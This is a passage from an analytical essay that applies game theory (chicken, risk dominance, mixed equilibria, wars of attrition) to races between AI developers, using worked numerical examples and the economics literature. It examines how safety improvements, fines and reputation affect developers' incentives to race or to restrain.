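A laggard in this position will lose whatever it does. By stopping in a way the leader can verify, it gives the leader room to slow down and make its system safer. If a pause by the leader would cut the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points, and there is a one in five chance that the leader would pause in response, the laggard's restraint cuts the risk by 2 points. The leader can reasonably pause if it would notice the laggard starting again, could still win after resuming, and expects no breakthrough that would let the laggard leap ahead.

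This argument differs from that of Roussel and colleagues mainly on whether the laggard can still win. In the forum post the laggard has no chance, so racing gains it nothing, whereas in the Subversion example racing more than triples its chance of winning because the frontrunner is cautious. That frontrunner would pause whether or not the laggard yielded, so yielding could not make it more careful. The forum post's second condition rules out such caution.

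An edit to the post in May 2026 mostly withdrew the argument, because progress towards superintelligence might be too uneven for the leader to be sure of its lead, and because a short pause now seemed far from enough to make such a system safe. The first reason weakens the assumption that the laggard is bound to lose, and the second reduces what the laggard could gain by yielding. A leader could try to create the conditions the argument needs by racing harder to make its lead unassailable, but that would increase the danger if the laggard did not yield.

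### Conventions and first moves

When the game is chicken, the sides need a way to choose between two stable outcomes, in each of which one side races and the other restrains. Animals can settle a fight in favor of the owner because both can see who arrived first. AI developers could follow a similar convention, such as that whoever is behind holds back. The convention can hold even if the sides think it unfair, as long as each expects the other to follow it, because neither then gains by breaking it.

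Such a convention is hard to apply when nobody knows who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that AI firms keep more advanced systems inside the company than the ones they release. Two firms could each judge the other by its public products, conclude that the other was behind, and race, leading to the clash that the convention was meant to prevent.

Moving first can also settle which side restrains. In the worked example, if one developer has visibly committed to racing, its rival gets −0.72 by restraining and −0.96 by racing. The rival therefore restrains, and the first mover gets 0.20. If the first mover had committed to restraint instead, the rival would have raced and the first mover would have got −0.72. The first mover thus gains 0.92 by committing to racing rather than restraint, which is nearly the value of the prize.

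The commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. An announcement that a company could quietly drop would not be enough, but money already spent on computing equipment with no other use might be. A side can also try to commit itself by raising the shared risk, as in brinkmanship. But both sides may commit before either has seen the other do so, and each then gets −0.96. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) point out in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* that Thomas Schelling saw this problem in 1960. A player who could gain by committing may hold back for fear that the other is about to commit too.

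First moves have a different effect when each side wants to match its rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that would each prefer to stop if, and only if, the other stopped too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. In chicken, a firm that stopped first would only encourage its rival to continue.

### Risk dominance

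The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* as a criterion for choosing between two equilibria when the players do not know which one to expect. It selects the equilibrium that is safer to play under that uncertainty. In a game with two players and two choices each, the criterion uses the amount each player would lose by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the product of the two players' losses is larger.

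Suppose one developer in the worked example has a 7% risk of failure and the other 8%. Racing alone is worth 0.30 to the safer developer and 0.20 to the riskier one. If both race, each gets −0.872. A developer that restrains while its rival races is exposed to the risk from the rival's project, so the safer developer gets −0.72 and the riskier one gets −0.63.

| | Safer developer (7%) | Riskier developer (8%) |
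|---|---|---|
| Gain from racing if the rival restrains | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Gain from restraining if the rival races | 0.152 | 0.242 |

In the equilibrium where the safer developer races, it would lose 0.300 by restraining, and its rival would lose 0.242 by joining the race, which gives a product of 0.073. In the other equilibrium, the losses are 0.200 and 0.152, with a product of 0.030. The equilibrium in which the safer developer races has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant.

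Harsanyi and Selten's full method starts with what the players believe. The table implies that the safer developer prefers to race unless it thinks its rival is more than 66% likely to race. The riskier developer's limit is 45%. Neither knows what the other believes, so each treats every belief the other could hold, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The safer developer therefore puts its rival's chance of racing at 45%, which is below its own limit, so it races. The riskier developer puts its rival's chance at 66%, which is above its own limit, so it restrains. These first guesses already lead to an equilibrium, and neither developer has reason to revise its guess.

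Van Damme and Hurkens apply the same idea to two firms deciding how much to produce. Each can commit early to a large output, or wait and respond to the other's choice. If each firm can only make its best commitment or wait, the payoffs have the same order as in chicken: committing alone is best, followed by both waiting, waiting while the rival commits, and both committing. The firm with lower production costs gains more by committing alone than its rival does, and if both commit, it still makes a profit while its rival makes a loss. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the low-cost firm commits.

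Some theoretical work supports the idea that rational players would follow this criterion. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, suppose that each player sees the payoffs with a small error. A player who sees payoffs that make one choice best whatever the other player does will take it. Knowing this, the other player can rule out some of their own choices, which lets the first player rule out more, and so on. As the errors shrink towards zero, this reasoning leads the players of a two-by-two game to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

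The safer developer will not necessarily race. The criterion uses each side's own valuation of the outcomes, so it can favour a reckless side over a careful one. If the riskier developer thought it would lose 7 instead of 9 in a disaster, the product would be 0.028 for the equilibrium where the safer developer races and 0.055 for the one where the riskier developer does. The riskier developer would then race because it cared less about the danger.

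If both developers have an 8% risk, the products are equal and risk dominance gives no answer. The problem is more serious if each thinks its own risk is 7% and its rival's is 8%, because each then concludes that it should be the one to race. Developers also have more than two choices in practice, since they can slow down without stopping. Van Damme and Hurkens had to solve their full game, with every possible level of output, to confirm the answer from the simple multiplication, and they warn that the two methods disagree in some other games.

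### What the yielding side loses

Whatever settles who yields, the result can be very unequal. If the safer developer races, it expects to gain 0.30, while its rival expects to lose 0.63 and has no chance of the prize. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* discusses "complementary" coordination problems, in which people have to do different things for their actions to fit together. Her models show that coordinating can itself produce lasting inequality, even with very few assumptions about human psychology. A convention that the lagging developer waits might do the same, since it would avoid a clash but keep that developer behind.

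Animals that follow the ownership rule can expect to be the owner in some contests and the intruder in others, so their gains and losses may even out. But a race for a decisive technology may happen only once, and a state that expected to lose everything by following the rule would have little reason to do so, especially if it regarded the rival's victory as a disaster.

One possible reply to this objection is that the side that races could compensate the side that yields, for instance with money or a share of the benefits from the new system. In the worked example, however, the racer cannot afford full compensation. The safer developer gains 0.30 by racing alone, and its rival would need 0.63 to be as well off as under a joint pause. The same is true wherever equal risks make the example a game of chicken, because it is chicken only when p is above 1/(1 + 2D), and above that limit the racer's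 gain is smaller than the loss it causes.

A payment in the other direction would do more good. If the riskier developer restrained and paid the safer one between 0.30 and 0.63 to restrain too, both would be better off than if the safer one raced. The agreement would have to bind both developers, because the riskier one could otherwise gain 0.20 by racing once the safer one had stopped. The payment would also reward the safer developer for being ready to race, and might encourage others to threaten to race.

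An authority with power over both developers could avoid that problem by making a lone racer pay the side that held back. If the charge were more than 0.30, neither developer would gain by racing alone, and restraint would be the best choice for both. The authority would have to collect the money before development began, since a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay. A government could impose such a rule on companies in its own country, but rival states have no comparable authority above them.

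The sides might also take turns. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values of growth, risk and patience, two firms can each do better by taking turns at risky development than if both kept pace with safety. Each firm accepts its rival's turn because its own will follow. But if the first system to succeed gave its owner lasting control, the side that had waited could not count on getting a turn.

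## Mixed equilibria: how one actor's risk changes the other's conduct

If neither a convention nor a first move settles who yields, a game of chicken still has a third equilibrium, in which each side races with some probability. There, how often a side races depends on its rival's payoffs, not its own. If one developer fears disaster more, it races as often as before, but its rival races less. If one developer makes its project safer, its rival races more, and the total risk of disaster can rise.

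Game theorists noticed this kind of effect in the 1940s and still disagree about when to expect it in practice. Few researchers have looked for it in AI races. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, define their equilibria only for pure strategies, which involve no randomization, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lists only pure-strategy equilibria. The worked example, with its illustrative numbers, is therefore the simplest way to see what the effect would mean for AI.

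### Why a side's chance of racing depends on its rival's payoffs

Call the two sides developer 1 and developer 2, and let q1 and q2 be their chances of racing. Developer 1 is willing to choose at random only if racing and restraining have the same expected payoff. This is the indifference condition from the hawk-dove game, and the only probability in it is developer 2's. With developer 1's payoffs written as T1, R1, S1 and P1, it gives

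q2 = (T1 − R1) / ((T1 − R1) + (S1 − P1)).

The same steps give q1 in terms of developer 2's payoffs. A change in developer 1's payoffs therefore changes q2 but not q1, as long as the game is still chicken. By the formula, raising T1 or P1, which makes racing more attractive to developer 1, makes developer 2 more likely to race, while raising R1 or S1 makes developer 2 less likely to race.

In the worked example, each project has an 8% risk of failure and a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 9. A developer gains 0.20 by racing against a rival that restrains, and 0.239 by restraining against a rival that races, so in the mixed equilibrium each races with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.239), or 45.5%.

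Now suppose that developer 1 would lose 10 in a disaster instead of 9, while developer 2 would still lose 9. Developer 1's gain from racing alone falls to 0.12, and its saving from restraint rises to 0.313. Developer 2's chance of racing becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.313), or 27.7%. Developer 1 still races 45.5% of the time, because developer 2's payoffs haven't changed.

If developer 2 kept racing as often as before, developer 1 would now always restrain. Developer 1 is willing to keep mixing only if developer 2 races less often, which makes racing less dangerous for developer 1. The proof shows what must be true if both sides are still mixing after the change, but it doesn't identify anything that would cause developer 2 to hold back.

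### When one project's risk threatens both sides

A change in one project's risk of failure is more complicated than a change in one side's fear, because a failure harms both sides. Let p1 and p2 be the two projects' risks and D the cost of a disaster to each side. Developer 2's payoffs are:

- T2 = 1 − p2(1 + D)
- R2 = 0
- S2 = −p1D
- P2 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)/2 − (1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2))D

Subtracting P2 from S2 leaves (1 − p1)(p2D − (1 − p2)/2), so developer 1 races with probability

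q1 = T2 / (T2 + (1 − p1)(p2D − (1 − p2)/2)).

Developer 1's own risk now affects how often it races, but only through the factor 1 − p1, which barely changes when p1 moves by a percentage point. The formula for q2 is the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. In that formula p1 is multiplied by D, so a small change in developer 1's risk has a large effect on q2.

With D = 9 and developer 2's risk fixed at 8%, the results are:

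| Developer 1's risk of failure | Developer 1 races | Developer 2 races | Total disaster risk, mixed equilibrium | Total risk if only developer 1 races | Total risk if only developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 45.3% | 66.4% | 8.3% | 7% | 8% |
| 8% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 7.2% | 8% | 8% |
| 9% | 45.8% | 23.4% | 5.9% | 9% | 8% |

Lowering the risk of developer 1's project from 8% to 7% raises the total risk to 8.3%, because developer 2 races 66.4% of the time in the new mixed equilibrium, up from 45.5%. If developer 2 had kept racing at the old rate, the total risk would have fallen to 6.7%. If the risk of developer 1's project instead rises to 9%, developer 2 races less than a quarter of the time and the total risk falls to 5.9%.

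This reversal does not occur in the asymmetric equilibria. If developer 1 races, any reduction in its project's risk lowers the total risk by the same amount. If developer 2 races, developer 1's project never runs, so its safety makes no difference. Helping one developer with safety would therefore do good or have no effect in the asymmetric equilibria, but do harm in the mixed one.

Developer 1 would also have a reason to refuse the help. Cutting its risk from 8% to 7% lowers its expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium from −0.33 to −0.48, because its rival races more often. Developer 2's payoff rises from −0.33 to −0.29, although its own risk is unchanged.

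### From tennis to crime

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described an early version of the effect in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They observed that when each player has two choices, raising one of the payoffs makes both players less likely to use the strategies that lead to it. Crawford and Smallwood (1984), in *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games*, identified the principle behind this observation and extended it to zero-sum games with more choices. Both players' probabilities change in these games because changing one player's payoff also changes the other's.

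The effect on the rival is easier to see when only one player's payoff changes. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* (Rasmusen, 1996) uses a game loosely based on tennis, in which the server chooses forehand or backhand and the receiver tries to guess which. When the receiver's payoff for correctly anticipating a forehand rises from 9 to 90, the receiver still prepares for a forehand 40% of the time, but the server cuts forehands from 40% to about 6%.

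The political scientist George Tsebelis thought this had serious consequences for public policy. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares a person without an umbrella, who has to decide whether to go out when it might rain, with a driver in a hurry, who has to decide whether to speed when the police might be patrolling. The police respond to what people do, but rain doesn't. Tsebelis calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and finds this mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations.

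His best-known example is crime, which he took up again in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Potential offenders prefer to break the law if the police are not enforcing it, and the police prefer to save the effort of enforcement if nobody is breaking the law. A heavier penalty at first deters offenders. The police notice that crime has fallen and patrol less, which makes crime attractive again. In the new equilibrium, people offend as often as before, but the police patrol less.

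The critics accepted the mathematics but disputed how widely it applies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out general conditions under which a change in a player's payoffs does affect that player's own behaviour. Whether it does depends on how the player is linked to the others in the game.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) gives a simple case of such a link, a tax-evasion game in which the tax agency collects the fines. Suppose that a taxpayer owes 100, an audit costs the agency 20, and a taxpayer caught cheating must pay the 100 plus a fine of 100. The paper's formulas then give evasion 10% of the time and an audit 50% of the time. If the fine doubles to 200, audits fall to 33%, as Tsebelis would expect, but evasion also falls, to 6.7%. The agency now collects more from each cheat it catches, so auditing is worthwhile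 at a lower rate of evasion. If the extra 100 went to someone other than the agency, evasion would stay at 10%.

A shared disaster also links the two sides' payoffs, but in the worked example the link is too weak for a developer's own risk to have much effect on its own conduct. Lowering developer 1's risk from 8% to 7% changes its chance of racing by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, found that the result also fails if the policy-maker moves first. If both sides move at once, it holds only when they choose among separate options, such as patrolling or staying in, and only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs. In the worked example, as developer 1's risk falls from 8% towards 5.3%, the total risk in the mixed equilibrium rises to about 10.2%. Below 5.3%, developer 1 races whatever its rival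 does, developer 2 restrains, and the total risk drops to that of developer 1's project alone. An improvement in developer 1's safety could therefore increase the total risk unless it is large enough to cross that threshold.

Later work on crime shows that the conclusions depend on the details of the model. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, used empirical studies to revise the payoffs in Tsebelis's game and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, let the inspector move first and found that a larger reward for catching offenders increases crime. In Tsebelis's version, where both sides move at once, the same change reduces crime.

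The crime game also differs from chicken in having no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the police always patrol, nobody offends, and if nobody offends, the police stop patrolling. The mixed equilibrium is therefore the only steady pattern to predict in the crime game, whereas chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria as well.

### Who gains from caution

*The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games* (Engelmann and Steiner, 2006) shows that risk aversion often helps a player in a mixed equilibrium. Chicken is one of the games in which it always helps, whatever the rival's payoffs are. People usually expect risk aversion to weaken a player, as it does in bargaining, where a player who is more afraid of ending up without a deal tends to get a worse one.

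Their reasoning applies to a race. Racing is the bigger gamble because its two payoffs, T and P, are further apart than those of restraint, R and S. A player who dislikes risk therefore needs better odds to be willing to race, which requires the rival to restrain more often. A rival's restraint always benefits a player in chicken, so the cautious player is better off. A greater fear of disaster has the same effect. If developer 1 acts as though a disaster would cost it 10 when the true cost is 9, and developer 2 knows this, developer 1's true expected payoff rises from −0.33 to −0.16.

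In *Mixed Equilibrium* (2012), Souza and Rêgo find that a player can gain in a mixed equilibrium by giving up some of its own payoff, which economists call burning money. This can happen if the player prefers one of the rival's choices regardless of what it does itself. In chicken, a player gains from a cut in its highest payoff (T) or its lowest (P).

In the mixed equilibrium, fining one developer for racing makes its rival race less often. Suppose developer 1 agrees to pay 0.10 whenever it races. It still races 45.5% of the time, but developer 2's chance of racing falls from 45.5% to 22.8%. Developer 1's expected payoff improves from −0.33 to −0.16, even after paying the fines. If a government imposed the same fine on both developers, each would race 22.8% of the time and the total risk of disaster would fall from 7.2% to 3.6%. Each developer would race less because its rival was fined,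 but an official who saw only the figures for the shared fine would conclude that fines deter the developers who pay them.

These gains disappear if the sides settle on an equilibrium in which one of them yields. Engelmann and Steiner cite work by the economist Strobel, who studied such equilibria in chicken and found that evolution would favour increasingly risk-loving players. Risk dominance can likewise select the equilibrium in which a reckless developer races and a careful one holds back. A developer deciding whether to appear cautious or reckless would therefore need to know which kind of equilibrium it was in.

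### What mixing could mean

The head of an AI company is unlikely to decide whether to race by tossing a weighted coin. Randomizing makes sense for a tennis player, who does worse if the opponent can guess the next shot. In chicken, a side that intends to race wants its rival to know, because the rival will then restrain. Similarly, Chiarini and Marzano, writing on tax evasion, find it plausible that inspectors choose at random whom to check, but not that tax evaders decide at random whether to cheat. They also repeat the old objection that a player who expects the rival to follow the equilibrium mix has no reason to follow it too.

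One answer is to treat the probability as a belief. Developer 1 may have already decided what to do, and 45.5% is the probability developer 2 assigns to developer 1 racing. Neither developer then has to randomize, but the own-payoff result becomes harder to believe. When developer 1's project becomes safer, developer 1 must think developer 2 is more likely to race than before, or it would no longer be indifferent between racing and holding back. It is unclear why it would think this. If developer 2 learned of the improvement, it would more naturally expect developer 1 to race, and so would have more reason to hold back.

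John Harsanyi gave the best-known answer in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows. Each player then has a definite preference and acts on it, but the choice looks random to a rival who cannot see the reasons. As the private differences shrink towards zero, the frequencies of the two choices approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this *purification*.

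In the worked example, suppose each developer gets a private bonus from racing, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. A negative bonus is a drawback, such as trouble with staff who object to the race. In the equilibrium that corresponds to mixing, a developer races if its bonus is above about 0.001 and otherwise restrains. Neither developer randomizes, but each races 45.7% of the time, close to the original 45.5%.

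Purification explains how a mixed equilibrium could describe people who never choose at random. Chiarini and Marzano consider it the correct reading of the crime game. But it leaves open how the two sides would come to hold the right beliefs about each other, and whether they would keep those beliefs after a mistake.

### What happens when the two sides adjust

Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, studied players who meet repeatedly and learn from what they see. They assumed that players choose whatever is best given their current beliefs, without trying to influence the rival's later choices. They also assumed that a player who sees a rival choose a higher action than expected does not then expect lower ones. Several standard models of learning satisfy this second assumption, including one in which players count how often the rival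 has made each choice.

Echenique and Edlin's theorem concerns strategic complements, whereas racing in chicken is a strategic substitute. The theorem still covers chicken because, with only two players and two choices, the actions can be relabelled. If racing counts as developer 1's "higher" action and restraining as developer 2's, each side's higher action encourages the other's. Echenique and Edlin conclude that, apart from borderline cases, the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game is either the only equilibrium or unstable.

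Suppose the two developers' beliefs are slightly wrong. Developer 1 thinks there is a 44% chance that developer 2 will race, and developer 2 thinks there is a 47% chance that developer 1 will. Racing is the better choice only if the rival's chance of racing is below the equilibrium figure of 45.5%, so developer 1 races and developer 2 restrains. Each takes the other's choice as evidence for its mistaken belief. Developer 1 becomes more confident that its rival will restrain, and developer 2 that its rival will race, so they repeat the same choices from then on.

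Not every mistake has this result. If both developers started at exactly 44%, both would race and then revise their beliefs upwards. But a slight difference between them is enough for one to end up racing and the other restraining. Chance can also create that difference. If both really did mix, developer 1 would race alone about a quarter of the time, and a run of such outcomes would lead both to expect it.

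This process also changes the effect of a safety improvement. Suppose both developers have been racing 45.5% of the time when developer 1's risk falls from 8% to 7%. Developer 1 now prefers to race as long as developer 2's chance of racing is below 66.4%, so it races. Developer 2 sees developer 1 racing more and restrains. They reach the equilibrium where only the safer developer races, and total risk is 7%. In the new mixed equilibrium, developer 2 would race more often and total risk would be 8.3%, but the developers' adjustments lead away from that outcome.

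Tsebelis's account of crime does not have this problem. When police and offenders respond to each other, each adjustment tends to offset the previous one, and Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps showed in 1993 that the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game is stable under learning if it is the only equilibrium. The evidence that makes the own-payoff result credible for crime therefore does not support it in chicken.

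Many economists dismiss unstable equilibria, and McLennan gives the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes as an example of one they generally reject. In that game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Like Chicken, it has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes and one in which both do. The simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) mostly support this view. They paired learning agents, some of which modelled human loss aversion, and most pairs playing the battle of the sexes drifted towards an equilibrium without randomizing. Several pairs in repeated games did settle on even odds.

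Purification offers only a partial defence. Echenique and Edlin prove that for an error in beliefs of any given size, a purified equilibrium is unstable if the private differences between players are small enough. They also cite Sandholm, who found such equilibria stable in symmetric two-player games when the errors are small compared with the private differences. Stability therefore depends on how large the private differences are relative to the errors.

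When private bonuses range from −0.01 to 0.01, a rise of one percentage point in the rival's chance of racing lowers a developer's own chance by about 22 points, so small errors grow. When the bonuses range from −0.3 to 0.3, the same rise lowers it by only about 0.7 points, and errors shrink. Errors stop growing when the range widens to about −0.22 to 0.22. At that range, a few developers would dislike racing so much that they would restrain whatever the rival did.

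Larger private differences can make the equilibrium stable, but they also remove the perverse effect. With bonuses between −0.3 and 0.3, each developer initially races 48% of the time. If developer 1's risk falls to 7%, its chance of racing rises to 84% and developer 2's falls to 22%, while the total risk stays at about 7.5%. In this example, a fall in one developer's risk makes its rival race more only when the equilibrium is unstable.

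A better defence of the mixed equilibrium is that two developers may face a decisive race only once, whereas Echenique and Edlin describe players who learn over many rounds. Neither developer could then learn from the other's choices, and if nothing distinguishes them, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats them alike. But a mixed equilibrium requires accurate beliefs, which in the interpretation Osborne gives come from experience that developers in a one-time race would not have. Timing games, in which each side waits for the other to stop, have mixed equilibria with the same property and raise the same difficulty. Only experiments can show how people actually behave.

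The mixed equilibrium is easier to justify when many similar players meet at random and cannot tell their roles apart, as in biology's hawk-dove model. A population in which 45.5% race is then stable. But one developer's risk then has little effect on the others. If a single developer in a large population cut its risk to 7%, it would always race, and the others' conduct would barely change.

A safety improvement that every developer adopted would still lead more of them to race. *Comparative Statics with Never Increasing Correspondences* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2006) explains that in games like chicken, a change that makes each player want to do more of something also leads the others to do more of it, which gives each a reason to do less. It shows that when all players act alike, the amount still goes up. In the worked example, cutting every project's risk from 8% to 7% raises the share that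 race from 45.5% to 66.2%, and the total risk when two developers meet rises from 7.2% to 9.0%. If each project's risk fell below 5.3%, all developers would race, and the total would not return to 7.2% until each project's risk fell to about 3.6%.

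## Wars of attrition: waiting for the other side to stop

In a one-shot game, each side decides only once whether to race or restrain. In practice, a racing developer can always put off stopping in the hope that its rival will give up first. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. Both sides incur losses for as long as it lasts, and when one stops, the other wins. It is a game of chicken spread out over time, with similar equilibria in which either one side gives way at once or both hold out for a random length of time. By contrast, each player in Tan's model of a deployment race wants to act first.

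Because these models include time, they can predict how long a dangerous race would last and how its length depends on what the rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the firms trust each other.

### The classical game

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) studies contests in which two animals display without touching, and the one that continues longer wins a prize worth v. Both animals' payoffs are reduced according to how long the contest actually lasts, so an animal that was ready to go on for an hour loses only ten minutes' worth if its opponent leaves after ten.

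No fixed persistence time is stable. If every animal held out for the same time, one that held out slightly longer would win every contest. If the losses from waiting that long exceeded half the prize's value, an animal that left immediately would also do better than the rest. The stable strategy is to choose a time at random from an exponential distribution whose mean is the time at which the losses from waiting equal the prize's value. An animal following it is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long the contest has already lasted.

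Each animal's expected payoff is zero. An animal will randomize only among waiting times with the same expected payoff, and one of these is leaving at once, which gains it nothing. On average, the animals together therefore lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth.

Maynard Smith also concluded that contestants should not reveal how long they intend to continue. If signals could be false, every animal would signal that it would never stop. An animal that honestly signalled that it would stop soon would encourage its opponent to wait. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied widely in length, and winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

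### How fast each side gives way

The two sides may value winning differently. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to side A and 5 to side B, and that each pays 1 per unit of time. Let b be the rate at which B gives way, so that B stops during a short interval dt with probability b × dt. If A waits through that interval, it pays 1 × dt and wins 10 with probability b × dt. A is indifferent between stopping now and waiting only if 10b = 1, so b must be 0.1. The same reasoning for B gives A a rate of 0.2. In general,

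a side's rate of giving way = the rival's cost per unit of time / the rival's prize.

A values winning twice as much as B, yet it gives way twice as fast and wins only a third of the time. Each side's rate of giving way depends on its rival's payoffs, just as its chance of racing does in the one-shot game. The contest lasts 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 3.3, units of time on average. Each side therefore expects to lose about 3.3 by waiting, which equals its expected winnings (a third of 10 for A and two thirds of 5 for B).

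Changes in cost have equally odd effects. If a government doubled A's cost of continuing, B's rate of giving way would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, while A's would stay the same. A would then win half the time instead of a third.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, extended the formula to costs and prizes that change over time. The cost becomes how fast the value of giving way is falling, and the prize is the difference between the value of winning and the value of giving way at that moment. If continuing became more dangerous as AI systems grew more capable, and the prize stayed the same, both sides would give way at an increasing rate.

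### When one side concedes at once

Hendricks and colleagues also describe equilibria without any waiting. If A expects B to hold out for more than 10 units of time, A's best reply is to stop immediately, because A would lose more by outlasting B than the prize is worth. B then wins 5 with no losses from waiting. In the reverse equilibrium, B stops immediately and A wins 10.

B's threat can work even though B would lose more than twice what it could win by holding out for that long, because B never expects to carry it out. At every moment B believes that A is about to stop, so it expects to win the prize by waiting a little longer and to lose almost nothing by doing so.

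A continuous range of equilibria lies between these extremes. In each, one side stops at the start with some probability, and if it does not, both sides stop at the usual rates. If B stops at the start half the time, A wins two thirds of all contests and its expected payoff rises from 0 to 5, while B's stays at 0. Only one side can have a positive chance of stopping at the start, because if A might also do so, B would gain by waiting an instant to see whether A stops.

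Equilibria with random waiting are fragile when the contest has a fixed last date. Hendricks and colleagues found that in most such applications, these equilibria exist only if, at exactly the same moment, both sides begin to prefer staying to the end over giving way. That is unlikely unless the sides are identical. If the moments differ, either one side gives way at the start or both continue to the end. Hendricks and colleagues also mention economists who prefer to predict immediate concession even where random waiting is possible.

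As in the hawk-dove game, a visible difference between the players, such as who arrived first, can determine who gives way. Without such a difference, something else has to determine which equilibrium they play.

### Doubt about the rival

Each side may know how much it values winning but not how much its rival does. In that case, each stops at a definite time, which is later the more it values winning, so neither needs to randomize.

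This kind of doubt does not determine which side yields. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a continuous range of equilibria remains, and that one rival may behave far more aggressively than the other because of a difference that has no effect on payoffs. In an example from Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, valuations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and waiting reduces a side's payoff by 1 per unit of time. A side that values winning at 2 holds out for 2 units of time in the symmetric equilibrium. In another equilibrium, it holds out for 0.67 units in the passive role and 6 in the aggressive role.

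*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) removes the ambiguity. In its model, two firms compete in a market and each decides when to leave. Neither knows the other's costs, and either may have costs so low that it would never leave, whatever its rival did. The longer a rival stays, the lower a firm believes its rival's costs to be. Under these assumptions, the game has only one equilibrium.

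A small change to the example with prizes of 10 and 5 shows how this can work. Suppose A and B each have a 1% chance of being stubborn, meaning they never stop.

1. To keep each other indifferent, A must still give way at an overall rate of 0.2 and B at 0.1.
2. At that rate, the chance that A is still in the contest falls to 1% after 23 units of time. From then on, only a stubborn A would remain. B would take 46 units to reach the same point.
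3. The two must reach it together. If A got there first, B would know that A would never stop, and would give up on the spot. But A would have foreseen this and waited for it.
4. B therefore has to give way at the very start with a probability of 90%. Its remaining 10% then falls to 1% over the same 23 units.

The side that values winning less now usually yields immediately, and A's expected payoff (if it is not stubborn) is 9 instead of 0. The effect is stronger when stubbornness is rarer. If each side has a 0.01% chance of being stubborn, B yields at the start 99% of the time. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero report that the economist Myatt reached a similar result in 2025 by adding a deadline instead of stubbornness. As the deadline moves further away, the side that seems weaker yields at once.

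Reputation can outweigh the size of the prize. If the chance of being stubborn is 20% for B and still 1% for A, A gives way at the start 75% of the time. A developer would have the same advantage if others believed it could not stop, so each developer has a reason to appear unable to stop.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that adding players who never stop selects a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to how much a side could value winning. Without a limit, some possible rival who would eventually stop would always hold out longer, so there is no date by which both sides must have finished. A model in which a state might place an almost unlimited value on leading in AI could therefore still have many equilibria. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also object that players who fight on regardless of their interests do not belong in a theory of rational choice. This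 objection does not apply to Fudenberg and Tirole's firms, because staying is in the interest of a firm with very low costs.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two AI firms would push a dangerous technology if, as the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said at Davos in January 2026, each would favour slowing down if its rivals did. The model has four main assumptions:

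- Each firm's technology advances at the same constant speed until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped can never restart.
- A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. After stopping, it still earns profits from what it has built.
- While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more advanced system.
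- Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk.

As in Polborn's model, a firm that stops alone does nothing to reduce the current danger. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, the game is a stag hunt, which becomes a war of attrition only if the firms cannot immediately see each other's decisions.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with firms that can. They imagine one that expects its rival's technology to stay frozen at its current level. By continuing, this firm increases its future profits by some percentage but risks a disaster that would wipe them all out. It should stop once the percentage gain per unit of time has fallen to the disaster rate. If the two firms are level, the date at which this happens is the *frozen-rival ceiling*, and no equilibrium takes the technology past it.

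The proof works backwards. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and one of them stops. The other sees that its rival's position is now fixed and stops too. A firm at the ceiling can therefore bring about a joint stop by stopping. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is, and even then it would do worse than by stopping.

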